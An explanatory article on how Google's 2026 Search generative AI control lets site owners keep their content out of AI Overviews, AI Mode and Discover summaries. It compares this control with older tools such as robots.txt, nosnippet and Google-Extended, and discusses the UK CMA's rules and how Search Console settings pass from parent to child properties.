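# How Google's 2026 publisher opt-out from AI Overviews works

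## Google's AI search features and the earlier ways to block them

The Search generative AI control is a setting in Search Console, the free Google service that site owners use to manage how their sites appear in Search. Owners can use the setting to keep a site's links and text out of Google's AI-written answers while leaving the site in the ordinary list of results. Google began testing the control in the United Kingdom in June 2026 and opened it to all websites worldwide on 31 August.

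The control covers AI-written answers in three places. AI Overviews are summaries on the results page, with links to some of the sources. AI Mode is a conversational version of Search that answers with AI-written text and links. Discover is a personalised feed of articles that now includes some AI-written summaries. Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, the post that announced the test.

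Site owners could restrict Google's use of their pages long before 2026. But because of how Search processes pages, none of the older tools could remove a page from AI Overviews without affecting its ordinary listing.

### From web page to AI Overview

When a gardening site publishes a page on lawn weeds, Google Search handles it in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. Googlebot, an automated program known as a web crawler, finds the page and downloads its text, images and video. Google then analyses the content, works out whether the page is the main version or a duplicate of another, and stores this information in its index, the database from which Search draws its results. When someone types a query, Google serves results by matching the query to pages in the index and putting them in order. This ordering is called ranking, and any input to it is a ranking signal. The gardening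 page then appears as a listing: a title that links to the site and, normally, a snippet, a line or two of text that shows what the page contains.

An AI Overview uses the same index and ranking systems as ordinary search. Google's current guide for site owners gives the example of a user who wants to know how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model generates a set of related queries, such as ones about herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds, which run at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. The ranking systems retrieve pages from the index for these queries, Google's systems review the pages for relevant information, and the model writes an answer with links to pages that support it. A gardening page that ranks poorly for the user's question may therefore still contribute to the answer, because it ranks well for one of the narrower queries the model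 generated.

Many searches produce no AI Overview. Google told site owners in *AI features and your website*, an earlier version of the guide, that it shows one only where its systems find that it adds something to the ordinary results. Google also warned there that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques. A page linked in one may not be linked in the other, even for the same question.

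Grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means supplying retrieved web pages to a model when it answers, so that the answer draws on them. Grounding doesn't change the model itself, so if Google stops supplying the gardening page tomorrow, the model has to answer without it from then on. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Removing a page from the index doesn't reverse the adjustments from a training run that has already used it.

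Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could serve as a way around an opt-out. When the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), drew up rules for Google, several publishers warned that if they refused to let Google use their pages for grounding, it could fine-tune its search models on the same pages. In the final version, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), training therefore includes fine-tuning.

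Google says that its Search models use crawlable web content both to learn patterns and to ground their responses, so the same page can serve both purposes. The Search generative AI control stops the grounding and the display of links and content in the AI features, while a separate control covers training.

Google stated in its earlier guide that a page had to meet only two technical conditions to be linked in an AI Overview or AI Mode. It had to be indexed and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet. The current guide adds a third condition, that the site be included in the AI features in Search Console. Before June 2026, an owner could therefore keep a page out of AI Overviews only by making it fail one of the first two conditions, both of which are also required for a normal listing.

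### What the earlier tools blocked

Google's use of a single crawler made its AI features harder to block. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Google uses the content Googlebot collects in ordinary search listings, in AI features in Search, in AI services outside Search such as the Gemini assistant, and in developing the models behind them. The CMA noted that if Google ran separate crawlers for these purposes, publishers could refuse some uses at the point of crawling. With a single crawler, they had to let it in and then try to limit what Google did with the content.

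| Tool | Effect on AI Overviews | Effect on the ordinary listing |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule against Googlebot | Google cannot read the page for grounding | Google cannot read the page for ordinary results either |
| noindex | Removes the page | Removes the page |
| nosnippet | Stops use of the page's content as direct input | Removes the text snippet and video preview |
| max-snippet | Limits how much text can serve as direct input | Limits the snippet to the same length |
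| Google-Extended | None on grounding or display | None |
| Search generative AI control | Removes the site's links and content | None, according to Google |

A robots.txt file is a plain text file that lists which addresses on a site particular crawlers may or may not fetch. For years, Google pointed site owners to this file when they asked how to keep out of its AI answers. Google explained in its earlier guide that AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions", so the rule for Googlebot, its search crawler, was the proper way to control both. A site that blocked Googlebot therefore withheld its text from ordinary search results as well as from AI Overviews.

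Blocking the crawler also prevents Google from reading the other controls on AI Overviews, which are in the page's code or in the response that the server sends with it. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* warns that Google will ignore any such rule on a page that robots.txt blocks. If an owner blocks Googlebot and also adds a noindex rule, Google will ignore the noindex rule, and the page's address may still appear in search results.

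The noindex rule removes a page more cleanly. The owner puts it in the page's HTML or, for a PDF or an image, in the HTTP header, the technical information a server sends with a file. Google then leaves the page out of both its ordinary and its AI-written results. This suits a page that nobody should find through a search engine, but it is drastic for a business that depends on visitors. The CMA analysed data from a set of news and press publishers and found that Google Search and Discover together supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. It concluded that publishers had "no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their content.

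Of the earlier tools, nosnippet came closest to what publishers wanted. It leaves the page in the index and in the ranking but prevents Google from showing a text snippet or video preview, or using the content as a direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google confirmed to the CMA that Search does not use the content of nosnippet pages to create AI Overviews. The rule therefore blocked grounding, though Google's specification does not mention training.

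A nosnippet page keeps its title and link in search results, and sometimes a still image, but loses the text that helps people decide whether to click. The CMA judged that this was likely to reduce a site's traffic and affect its ranking. Its main published evidence on traffic is a Google study in which showing less detail from publishers' pages cut traffic to them by 45%.

Google published that figure in February 2019, in a blog post that called for changes to the EU's copyright directive, so it had an interest in showing how much snippets do for publishers. The display that Google tested only broadly resembled a nosnippet listing, and the study dates from before Search had any generative AI features. The loss might be smaller or larger on a results page where an AI Overview already answers many questions. The CMA also relied on internal Google data, which it redacted from the published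 document. Still, removing snippets almost certainly causes some loss, and even a loss half that size would have been too much for most publishers to accept in order to leave AI Overviews.

A less severe version of the same rule, max-snippet, sets a maximum number of characters. For example, `max-snippet:20` allows a snippet of up to 20 characters. A value of 0 has the same effect as nosnippet, and -1 lets Google choose the length. The limit applies both to the ordinary snippet and to the amount of text that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use as direct input. This makes it a weak opt-out, because a snippet long enough to attract readers lets the AI features use just as much text. The limit does not apply where the publisher has a licence agreement with Google or supplies the material as structured data, meaning facts that a site labels in its code for search engines to read, such as the details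 of a recipe.

Owners could be more selective with data-nosnippet, an HTML attribute that marks passages that can't be used in snippets. A newspaper could leave the first paragraph of an article open and mark the rest, which would give it a respectable listing. But the article would still qualify for a snippet, and therefore for a link in an AI Overview, and the open paragraph would remain available. Google can also still use structured data inside a marked passage.

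These page-level rules take effect only when Googlebot next visits the page. Google says that can take from several days to several months, depending on how often its systems find that the page needs refreshing, but an owner can ask for an earlier visit.

Google-Extended didn't affect a site's search listing, but it didn't block AI Overviews either. Google's *An update on web publisher controls* introduced it in September 2023 as a way for sites to choose whether to help improve Bard, the chatbot that later became Gemini, and the models that Google offers to businesses through Vertex AI. Sites list Google-Extended in robots.txt as they would a crawler, although no crawler has that name. Google fetches the pages with its usual crawlers and treats the entry as an instruction about how it may use those pages afterwards.

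When publishers first asked why Google-Extended did not cover AI answers in Search, a Google spokesperson gave the same reason as the guide. AI was "built into Search, not bolted on", according to the October 2023 statement, which the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. A publisher who used Google-Extended therefore withheld pages from training and from grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, but could still find them in an AI Overview. The CMA also complained that Google had left unclear whether Google-Extended applied to other AI-generated content outside Search. *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page for the new setting, now also directs owners to Google-Extended to limit the training of the models behind the AI search features.

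### How the control came about

Google had considered letting publishers opt out of its AI answers separately from the rest of Search while those answers were still an experiment called Search Generative Experience (SGE). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* describes six options listed in an internal document that came out in the US antitrust case over Google Search. One would have let publishers keep their content from being displayed in SGE while Google continued to use it for training, and another would have let them withhold it from grounding. Together, these two options come close to what Google released in 2026. It is unclear from the document how hard either would have been to build.

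The pressure to offer such a choice came largely from the UK. A new competition regime for digital markets took effect there on 1 January 2025, and the CMA opened an investigation into Google two weeks later (CMA, 2025). On 10 October 2025, the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. The status applies to a firm with substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity, and it allows the CMA to impose rules on the firm's conduct. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. PPC Land's *CMA designates Google with strategic market status following investigation* (2025) incorrectly dates the designation to 30 September; the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* gives the date as 10 October.

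On 28 January 2026 the CMA opened its consultation on a rule about publishers' content. Google replied the same day in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, saying it was "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out of the AI features in Search specifically. It said any new control had to be simple and scalable for site owners and must not make Search fragmented or confusing. By 18 March Google was developing such controls, according to its formal response to the consultation.

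On 3 June 2026, the CMA imposed its Publisher Conduct Requirement, most of which took effect six months later. The same day, Google announced that it was starting to test the control with a subset of site owners in the UK. Google presented the control as a response to publishers and creators as well as to regulators, but the timing suggests that the CMA mattered more. Google had defended a single control for all of Search since 2023, and did not say publicly that it was considering a change until the day the CMA's consultation opened.

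The control took effect on 17 June, according to the Google help page that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) covered on 25 June. At that point, only UK sites had access. Owners elsewhere began to find the setting in their accounts around 9 July, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026) collected sightings from people with sites in the United States and reported that the setting had appeared overnight for the outlet's own site. Some people saw the control on only a few of their sites.

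Google completed the rollout on 31 August 2026 by making the control available to all websites worldwide. It announced this in a short note on its existing pages, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) quoted the next day. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) gives the same date for the control and for the new Search Console reports, which show how often a site appears in the AI features.

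## Which AI features and uses the opt-out covers

In June, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google's help page for the control listed AI Overviews, AI Mode and the generative AI features in Discover. The list does not appear to have grown since. Search Engine Journal described the same three when the control reached all websites on 31 August. On 1 December, the Search Console reports that accompany the control still covered the same parts of Search, according to *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026).

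Google expects to add to the list as Search develops, so an owner who opts out today may also be opting out of features Google hasn't built yet. On the help page, Google doesn't promise to ask owners again when it adds a feature.

The Discover entry is the vaguest. In its announcement of 3 June, Google gave the example of "AI Overviews in Discover". The help page uses the wider phrase "generative AI features in Google Discover", and Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) uses almost the same words. The wider phrase could cover more than summaries. John Shehata, founder of NewzDash, which sells search-tracking software to news publishers, reports in *Top Stories in AI Overviews* (2026) that Google is adding both AI-written summaries and clusters of related stories to the feed.

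A newspaper article can appear in Discover as an ordinary card in the feed or as a source for an AI summary. Opting out removes the article from the summary, but it can still appear as an ordinary card. When the test began, 9to5Google reported that sites opting out would continue to appear in the regular feed.

### What stops when a site opts out

Opting out stops Google from showing the site's links and content in the AI features. It also stops Google from using text crawled from the site as input when a model writes an answer or a preview.

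*We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) gives an example of a results page with four links to the same site, three in the AI-written part and one in the ordinary list. Opting out removes the three AI links and leaves the ordinary one. It also changes the model's inputs, which isn't visible on the page but matters just as much to a publisher that objects to Google using its work to answer the question.

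If Google removed only the links, the gardening site from the earlier example would be worse off than before, because the model could still use the page's advice on weeds but readers couldn't find out where it came from. Some publishers would probably prefer the reverse, an answer that draws on other sites but has a link to theirs beside it. Google doesn't offer that. Shehata points out that in Discover, a publisher cannot block the AI summary and keep its links inside the same feature.

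Tying the two together is sensible because a link in an AI Overview normally supports something in the answer, and a page that Google never supplied to the model is unlikely to do that well. This reasoning applies less well to links that Google places inside an AI feature for another purpose, such as a row of news headlines.

The AI answer still appears after a site opts out. Google warns owners that content from other sites will remain available in the AI features and "may appear similar to yours". This is almost certain for lawn weeds, since many sites give the same advice and the model can write much the same answer without any one of them. The problem is harder for a newspaper that breaks a story, because rivals soon publish their own accounts, which the model can still use. The control applies to a site, so it can't protect facts that other sites have reported or an article that a partner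 has republished. It is probably most useful to publishers whose material has no close substitute, such as original test results or a specialist database.

### What continues after a site opts out

A site that opts out stays in ordinary search results, and Google says it doesn't use the opt-out as a signal for ranking or inclusion in other parts of Search. The opt-out doesn't affect the Gemini app or AI training.

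The control also doesn't override an owner's decisions about Merchant Center, where shops upload product details such as prices, or Google Ads, the company's advertising system. A shoe shop could opt its website out and still list its shoes and buy adverts. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* therefore treats shopping as a separate decision for retailers.

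Google doesn't say on the help page whether products from an excluded shop can still appear in an AI answer, but its wording suggests they can. The ban on use as an input applies to content "crawled from your site", whereas shops upload their product lists to Merchant Center themselves. A retailer that wants to stay out of AI answers altogether may therefore also have to review its Merchant Center settings.

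Google also reserves the right to use an excluded site's content "to power Google Search as a whole". It gives the example of helping its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. Pages about gardening might help Search recognise that "moss killer" and "getting rid of moss" are searches for much the same thing. This use involves AI but produces no written answer that could replace a visit to the site.

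The example is harmless enough for most publishers, but Google sets no outer limit on what powering Search may include. This control won't satisfy a publisher that objects to any machine learning on its pages. In the UK, Google now has to explain the limits of its controls more fully. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which set out how the regulator reads its rule, call for a description of each control with its "key exceptions and limitations".

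### One choice for every feature

An owner cannot leave AI Mode and stay in AI Overviews, or keep the Discover summaries and give up the rest. Publishers have objected to this since before the control existed. Eilidh Wilson, head of policy at the Professional Publishers Association, a UK trade body, complained in the autumn that publishers had to opt out of "basically all these different features, or none of them" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

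The Professional Publishers Association, the News Media Alliance and the reviews site Yelp argued for separate switches when they responded to the CMA's consultation. According to the CMA's summary in its final decision, they said the features do different jobs and give users different experiences. A publisher might reasonably conclude that AI Overviews bring in readers and AI Mode keeps them away, or the reverse.

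DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, was more worried about bundling. AI Overviews are so prominent on the results page that a publisher may feel it has to be in them. If one switch covers both features, that publisher must also let AI Mode use its work, even if it would otherwise refuse. DMG Media and others also expected separate switches to give them more bargaining power with Google, presumably because a publisher could ask for something in return for each feature it allowed. A few respondents thought finer controls would help markets for licensed content develop.

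Google replied that Search is an integrated product and more than a collection of separable features. It also told the CMA that its AI features were constantly changing, and that AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasingly working as "a unified experience rather than distinct silos". Google made this second argument against supplying separate data for each feature, but it applies equally to separate switches, because a switch for AI Overviews alone will be of little use if the two features merge.

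That is a fair point about the future, but it is somewhat at odds with Google's earlier warning to site owners that the two might link to different pages. The argument also doesn't explain why Discover has to share the switch. Discover is a feed that people read without typing a query, and Google already gives it a separate AI report in Search Console.

Discover may also be where the single switch most discourages publishers from opting out. Shehata writes that Discover supplies 70% or more of Google traffic for many of the publishers that NewzDash works with. That figure covers all of Discover, most of which the control may not affect, so it overstates what a publisher would lose by opting out. But a publisher that relies so heavily on Discover has good reason to worry about any setting that affects it. According to Abu-Fadel, David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a coalition of publishers working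 on AI standards, said that publishers may hesitate to opt out because one control affects several features.

The CMA accepted that separate switches could work. It decided not to require them because they might be more burdensome, too many options could make it harder for publishers to choose well, and it had seen no evidence that its aims depended on them. It considered it enough to give publishers a single choice over the AI features, which they could vary by directory and by page.

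The worry about complexity isn't very convincing. Three switches would be easier to understand than the page-by-page control that the CMA did require, and a publisher that didn't want separate settings could leave all three in the same position. The lack of evidence is a better reason, but publishers are poorly placed to supply any. Many of them asked the CMA for separate figures on each feature, and some argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode send readers to other sites at different rates. The CMA did not require those figures either. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's summary for publishers, describes the data that Google must provide as "aggregated across features such as AI Overviews and AI Mode". A publisher that suspects it is losing readers to AI Mode can't use these figures to show it.

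### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

In June 2026, Google began placing Top Stories, a row of headlines and images that link to news sites, inside AI Overviews. For some news searches, AI features and ordinary results no longer appear in separate parts of the page, which makes an opt-out from AI features harder to understand.

Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, found an example on the first try. A search for "Burnham social care" on 30 July produced an AI Overview with an introductory sentence followed by links to articles from the BBC, the Guardian and Caring Times. Before the change, those links would have been in their own box further down.

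NewzDash measured how often this happens. Among the trending-news results it tracked in which Google showed Top Stories at all, the row was inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of cases in the United States and 17.46% in the UK. It never found the row in both places on one page. The rate varied a great deal by subject. To the nearest whole per cent, it was:

| News category | United States | United Kingdom |
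|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 35% | 32% |
| World | 32% | 19% |
| National | 21% | 16% |
| Technology | 18% | 11% |
| Business | 18% | 17% |
| Sports | 16% | 21% |
| Breaking news and major headlines | 11% | 16% |
| Health | 2% | 0% |
| Science | 1% | No figure |

Shehata published these figures without a sample size or collection dates, but Tobitt reported that the analysis covered more than 17 million Top Stories in the 30 days to 28 July. NewzDash looked at results from over 40 countries and found the new placement only in the United States and the UK. The sample is large, but there is no public count for either country or for any category.

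The overall rates also depend on which searches NewzDash tracked. Six of the nine American categories are above the national figure of 15.5%, so much of the sample probably consists of searches for breaking news and major headlines, where the rate is lower. A tracker that followed more celebrity news would have reported a higher number. The figures are more than four months old, and Google was still introducing the format when NewzDash collected them.

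Shehata infers that a site that opts out will lose its place in the embedded row, a set of publishers' links inside an AI Overview. Google says links to an excluded site won't appear in AI Overviews. He calls this a high-confidence interpretation and says NewzDash will test it. Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* noted in late July that Google "has not said either way", and Google does not seem to have answered publicly since.

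Shehata's reading is very probably right about the embedded row, because any other result would contradict the help page's plain wording. It is much harder to predict what an excluded publisher gets instead. Suppose the Guardian had opted out before Tobitt's search. Google might have kept the row inside the AI Overview and replaced the Guardian with another newspaper, or it might have moved the whole row back to its own box, where the Guardian would still have been eligible. Moving the row would mean rearranging the page for everyone because one publisher had opted out, so a replacement seems more likely.

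If so, an excluded publisher could no longer appear in roughly one in six of the Top Stories rows on trending news, and about one in three for entertainment. A health publisher would lose almost nothing. These are shares of appearances, not visits. The embedded row is higher on the page and might attract more clicks than the old box, but NewzDash had no data comparing the two.

UK law may not settle the matter in publishers' favour. The CMA's Interpretative Notes state that publishers who opt out should not lose features such as snippets. But that protection applies to Search outside the AI features, and a row inside an AI Overview is arguably part of them now. The notes also prohibit changes intended to display excluded sites less favourably. However, Google moved the row for all publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and could readily explain the move by its stated aim of making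 links more prominent in AI answers.

A publisher could reply that Top Stories is an ordinary search feature that Google has put in a new place. A row of newspaper headlines doesn't depend on generative AI, and the CMA defines the features covered by its rule as "generative AI-dependent". On that argument, Google should show excluded publishers in the row wherever it appears, or give them an equivalent place elsewhere. The point will matter more if Google moves other long-standing features into its AI answers, because publishers would lose more by opting out with each move, even if the control itself stayed the same.

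### New features and the search agents

Google names the features that its control covers, and a list of names goes out of date. In the UK, the CMA's formal notice requires Google to ensure that the controls "evolve in an appropriate way" as its AI products change. The Interpretative Notes add what the CMA calls a product-agnostic definition, which depends on what a service does rather than what Google calls it. The controls should cover any service that responds to users' queries with a substantial amount of AI-generated output grounded on, or otherwise using, Search Content, which is the material that Google's search crawlers collect from publishers.

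An AI Overview clearly meets this definition, but an ordinary snippet copied from a page does not, because no model generated it. A short AI-written label beside a search result would be borderline, because the CMA gives no figure for what counts as substantial.

Google agreed with the CMA that the definition should not depend on particular products, but it objected to a draft rule that would also have required it to list every product covered. The CMA dropped the list so that Google would not have to update it after every minor change. This makes the rule more durable, but site owners may have to work out from a general description whether a new feature is covered. The CMA also strengthened the draft in publishers' favour by saying that Google should extend the controls to new features during development as well as at release, because a model may train on a publisher's pages long before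 the public sees the product.

The changes to Search that Google announced on 19 May 2026, two weeks before the CMA imposed its rule, may be the first test of what the opt-out covers. They included AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The requirement will apply to these changes, according to the Society for Computers and Law's report *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. But the opt-out may not cover everything an agent does, and its coverage is likely to depend on the task.

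An agent that searches for flats to rent and summarises what it finds should be covered, because it generates a good deal of text and draws on pages that Google has crawled. If it sends a new summary every week after the user has typed a single request, each summary is still most naturally a response to that request. The case for covering an agent that books a restaurant table is weaker, because it may write only a line of confirmation.

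How an agent reads a page could matter even more. The CMA defines Search Content by how Google collected it, either through Googlebot or through another Google crawler that does the same job for general search. If an agent used a different program to open a newspaper's page live at the user's request, Google could argue that the text was not Search Content and that the opt-out did not apply. The CMA could answer that the program was doing the same job as a search crawler. Neither the notice nor the notes deal with this case directly.

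None of this adds agents to Google's own list. If an agent works inside AI Mode, the existing control should cover it. If Google releases it as a separate Search feature, an excluded site will have to wait for Google to update the help page, or rely on the CMA. The Interpretative Notes are guidance, so Google may take another approach if it can show that it still complies with the requirement. The requirement also applies only to AI output shown to people in the UK. An American newspaper can benefit from it when a reader in the UK uses an agent, but Google decides which features the opt-out covers for readers in the US.

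## How a site signals the opt-out in Search Console

An owner opts out by changing a single setting in Search Console, without editing robots.txt or adding a tag to any page. This is easy for a small site with one owner. Larger sites need more care because the result depends on which part of the site an owner has registered and what the owners of other parts have chosen.

### Choosing a setting

Search Console is organised by property, meaning a site or part of a site that someone has registered there. A domain property such as example.com covers every address on the domain, including subdomains such as blog.example.com. A URL-prefix property covers only addresses that begin with a given string, such as https://example.com/recipes/.

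Before changing anything, a person must prove they control the property. For a domain property, this means adding a code from Google to the domain's DNS records, the settings browsers use to find the site. A URL-prefix property is easier to verify, by uploading a small file or adding a tag to a page.

The owner then opens the property, goes to Settings and selects Search generative AI. Google offers three choices:

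- **Include** lets the site's links and content appear in the AI features and help ground their answers.
- **Exclude** keeps them out.
- **Inherit control from parent** makes the property follow the setting of a larger property that contains it.

A property with no parent defaults to "include", and one with a parent defaults to "inherit". If nobody changes these settings, both kinds of property stay in the AI features.

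DMG Media, the Music Publishers Association and the lobby group Movement for an Open Web told the CMA that Google should need a publisher's explicit consent before using its content in generative AI, but the CMA kept the opt-out. The BBC and Guardian Media Group, among others, also wanted Google to notify publishers that the controls exist. The CMA's Interpretative Notes ask Google to publicise its explanation of the controls, not to notify every site owner. Large publishers have staff who follow such changes, so the default probably matters most for small sites.

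Google describes the opt-out as a choice for a property's owners. It doesn't say whether Search Console's full and restricted users, who have fewer powers, can change the control. An outside marketing agency with owner access presumably could, so a publisher may want to check who has that access.

A change generally takes a few days to take effect. Google says content will drop out within one or two days of the control going live, but some may take longer because the new setting has to reach every copy stored in Google's systems. For pages that Googlebot rarely visits, using the control is probably much faster than waiting for Googlebot to find a nosnippet tag.

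A few days is still too slow for news. If a newspaper publishes an exclusive at noon and only then excludes its folder, most of the interest in the story may have passed before the change takes effect. The newspaper would do better to publish exclusives in a folder that is already excluded. Google gives no separate estimate for how long a site takes to return to the AI features after opting back in, so an owner who wants to try opting out for a week should allow for a slow return.

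### How settings pass from parent to child

An owner can cover a whole site with one setting because a smaller property (the child) follows the setting of the larger property that contains it (the parent). For example, https://example.com/recipes/ is both a child of example.com and the parent of https://example.com/recipes/cakes/.

Google's rule for finding the setting of any property works like this:

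1. If an owner has set the property itself to include or exclude, that setting applies.
2. If the property is on inherit, go up to its nearest parent, then to the next, and use the first manual setting.
3. If no parent has a manual setting, use the setting of the top-level domain property, such as example.com. In that case it will still be on the default, include.

Two parents can never be equally near, because each parent sits inside the next one up. A setting also covers the property's subpages, so nobody has to register every folder.

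For example, the owner of a food site might exclude example.com but include https://example.com/recipes/, hoping that AI Overviews will send readers to the recipes. No other property in this example has a manual setting.

| Property | Nearest parent with a manual setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| https://example.com/recipes/cakes/ | https://example.com/recipes/ | Included |
| https://example.com/news/ | example.com | Excluded |
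| http://example.com/recipes/ | example.com | Excluded |
| https://www.example.com/recipes/ | example.com | Excluded |
| blog.example.com | example.com | Excluded |

A URL-prefix property covers only addresses that begin with its exact prefix, including "http://" or "https://". The http address in the third row is therefore outside the https property, even if both lead to the same recipes, and it follows the domain's setting instead.

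If the person who runs the cake section then excluded https://example.com/recipes/cakes/, the cake recipes would leave the AI features and the other recipes would stay. The rule also works in reverse, so a publisher can include the domain and keep out one valuable folder, as many will want to do.

### What a setting can miss

The inheritance rule can leave much of a site in the AI features when its owner believes the whole site is excluded. Excluding https://www.example.com/ has no effect on https://example.com/, blog.example.com or even http://www.example.com/, each of which needs its own setting.

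How much this matters depends on how the site handles its alternative addresses. Most sites redirect visitors from http to https and use one form of the name, with or without www, and Google normally indexes each page under one main address. Google doesn't explain on its help page which address the control uses, but it is presumably the one in the index. If so, an owner could exclude http://example.com/ and see "exclude" in Search Console, yet the site's pages could still appear in AI Overviews because Google indexes them under https. The safest option is to register the domain property and set the control there, since it covers every version of the address.

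Owners can also easily confuse "include" with "inherit". A folder with either setting behaves the same way while its domain is included. If someone later excludes the domain, a folder set to inherit leaves the AI features, but a folder set to include stays in them. An owner who chose "include" just to be sure may later find that the folder is still in the AI features after the company opted out.

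The last risk is that anyone who owns a folder's property in Search Console can override the parent setting. This could be an outside company that runs a newspaper's voucher pages, or a university department that runs its own folder. Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that Google updated its help page in early October to state that owners of the top-level domain property now see a notification when a child property overrides the parent setting.

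Owners have to open the control's own page to see the notification. Google mentions it only for owners of the top-level domain property, so a publisher that has registered just https://example.com/ may get no warning about its voucher pages.

Google describes no way for a parent property to lock its setting. The domain's owner should be able to register the same folder and change the control there, but the folder's other owner could change it back. The two would have to agree, or the domain's owner would have to remove the other owner's access. The lack of a lock also protects people who publish on someone else's domain. For example, a blogger at blog.example.com starts with the domain's setting but can change it.

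### Directories and single pages

A URL-prefix property can have its own setting, so a site can opt out a single directory, which is a set of addresses with the same prefix. Google's examples of child properties include https://example.com/business/cats/, a folder inside a folder. Early news reports gave the impression that the control works only on whole domains. PPC Land wrote at launch that it "covers entire domains" and that publishers would have to wait until March 2027 to exclude a subdirectory, and Search Engine Journal described an opt-out "at the domain level".

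The mistake is understandable, because Google's detailed help page doesn't seem to have been available on the day of the announcement. Search Engine Roundtable covered the help page only three weeks later. PPC Land also appears to have conflated two things that the CMA treated separately. The CMA gave Google extra time for page-level controls, which would let a publisher exclude one page and keep others in.

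Directory settings work well only when the pages a publisher wants to exclude have their own folder. A publisher with all its product tests under /reviews/ can exclude them quickly. A newspaper that files every story by date can't use a directory setting to separate its investigations from its football reports. It could move the investigations to a new folder, but that would change their URLs, which is a lot of work and can disrupt the site's search traffic.

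Page-level control would solve this. The CMA expects it to let more publishers opt out, particularly those whose sites mix content they could safely withdraw with content they couldn't. A publisher unhappy with how an AI Overview presents one article could withdraw that article alone. The Financial Times, Trainline and others argued that page-level control would also help publishers negotiate terms for supplying their content. A publisher could withhold its most valuable pages and offer Google a licence for them, without losing links to its other pages.

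Google at first objected to page-level opt-outs. It told the CMA that it would have to crawl pages repeatedly to keep up with publishers' choices, at a cost to itself and to them, and that users would get a fragmented and inconsistent experience. It also argued that page-level opt-outs might not fix systematic factual errors in AI answers. That is true, but most of the case for page-level control doesn't depend on correcting those errors.

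The crawling argument is fairly weak, because Googlebot already reads page-level rules such as nosnippet on its ordinary visits, and publishers accept the delay. The CMA had seen no evidence that a rule for the AI features would need more crawling, and noted that Google offers similarly precise controls elsewhere. Google later agreed that page-level controls were feasible, but said it needed nine months to build them. The CMA then moved directory- and page-level control from its draft guidance into the requirement itself, so Google can no longer choose another way to comply.

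As of 6 December 2026, Google doesn't appear to have released a page-level control or published a specification for one. Google updated its documentation for site owners in October, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc*. It added a section on the Search generative AI control and another on its existing page-level rules: the robots meta tag, data-nosnippet and X-Robots-Tag. None of these rules can keep a page out of the AI features without also affecting its ordinary snippet.

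An owner might be able to get much the same result today by registering a single page as a property. The inheritance rule doesn't distinguish articles from folders, and on many sites an article's address looks like a folder's, such as https://example.com/lemon-cake/. Excluding that prefix should remove the article and little else. An address without the final slash is riskier. If Search Console matches the prefix literally, https://example.com/lemon-cake would also cover https://example.com/lemon-cake-with-icing.

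Google doesn't present this as a way to control single pages, so an owner who tries it should check the result. It might work for a handful of articles, but a newspaper that publishes a hundred a day would have to register each one and change its setting by hand. That falls short of the "effective and efficient" control that the CMA requires.

### Signals that software can read

The obvious way to control individual pages would be a tag in each page's code. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association told the CMA that Google could add one much like those it already reads. A publisher's software could then insert the tag in every article marked as an exclusive on publication. The present control requires someone to log in to Search Console, and Google's help page doesn't describe a way for a publisher's software to change the setting.

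Google is also the only company that receives the setting. Any crawler can read a robots.txt file or a page tag, but Microsoft and OpenAI can't see what a publisher has chosen in its Google account. Licensing marketplaces can't use the setting to check which articles are for sale, and researchers can't use it to count how many newspapers have opted out. Google will have to give the CMA data on how many publishers use each control, but it only has to publish a summary or a non-confidential version of its reports.

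In other respects the account setting is better than robots.txt. Google doesn't have to wait for a crawler to fetch it, and knows that the instruction comes from someone who has proved control of the site. A line in robots.txt shows only that the server sent it, and on a shared site the person who edits that file may not own the articles.

Several publishers and trade bodies, including the BBC, DMG Media and the News Media Alliance, told the CMA that the benefits of the control would depend on such details. Respondents asked for, among other things, a control that could be automated, took effect quickly and was interoperable, meaning that the same instruction would work with other companies' systems. Google replied that requiring these qualities for page-level controls would be disproportionate and would not make them more effective. It also warned that both it and publishers would suffer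 if it built one system and the industry then settled on another.

The worry about competing standards is reasonable, but it supports adopting a common signal. The claim that automation wouldn't make the control more effective is hard to accept for a large news site, which can't manage thousands of pages by hand. Google's position also fits poorly with its January description of its existing controls as "based on open standards like robots.txt", since the control it released five months later uses no open standard.

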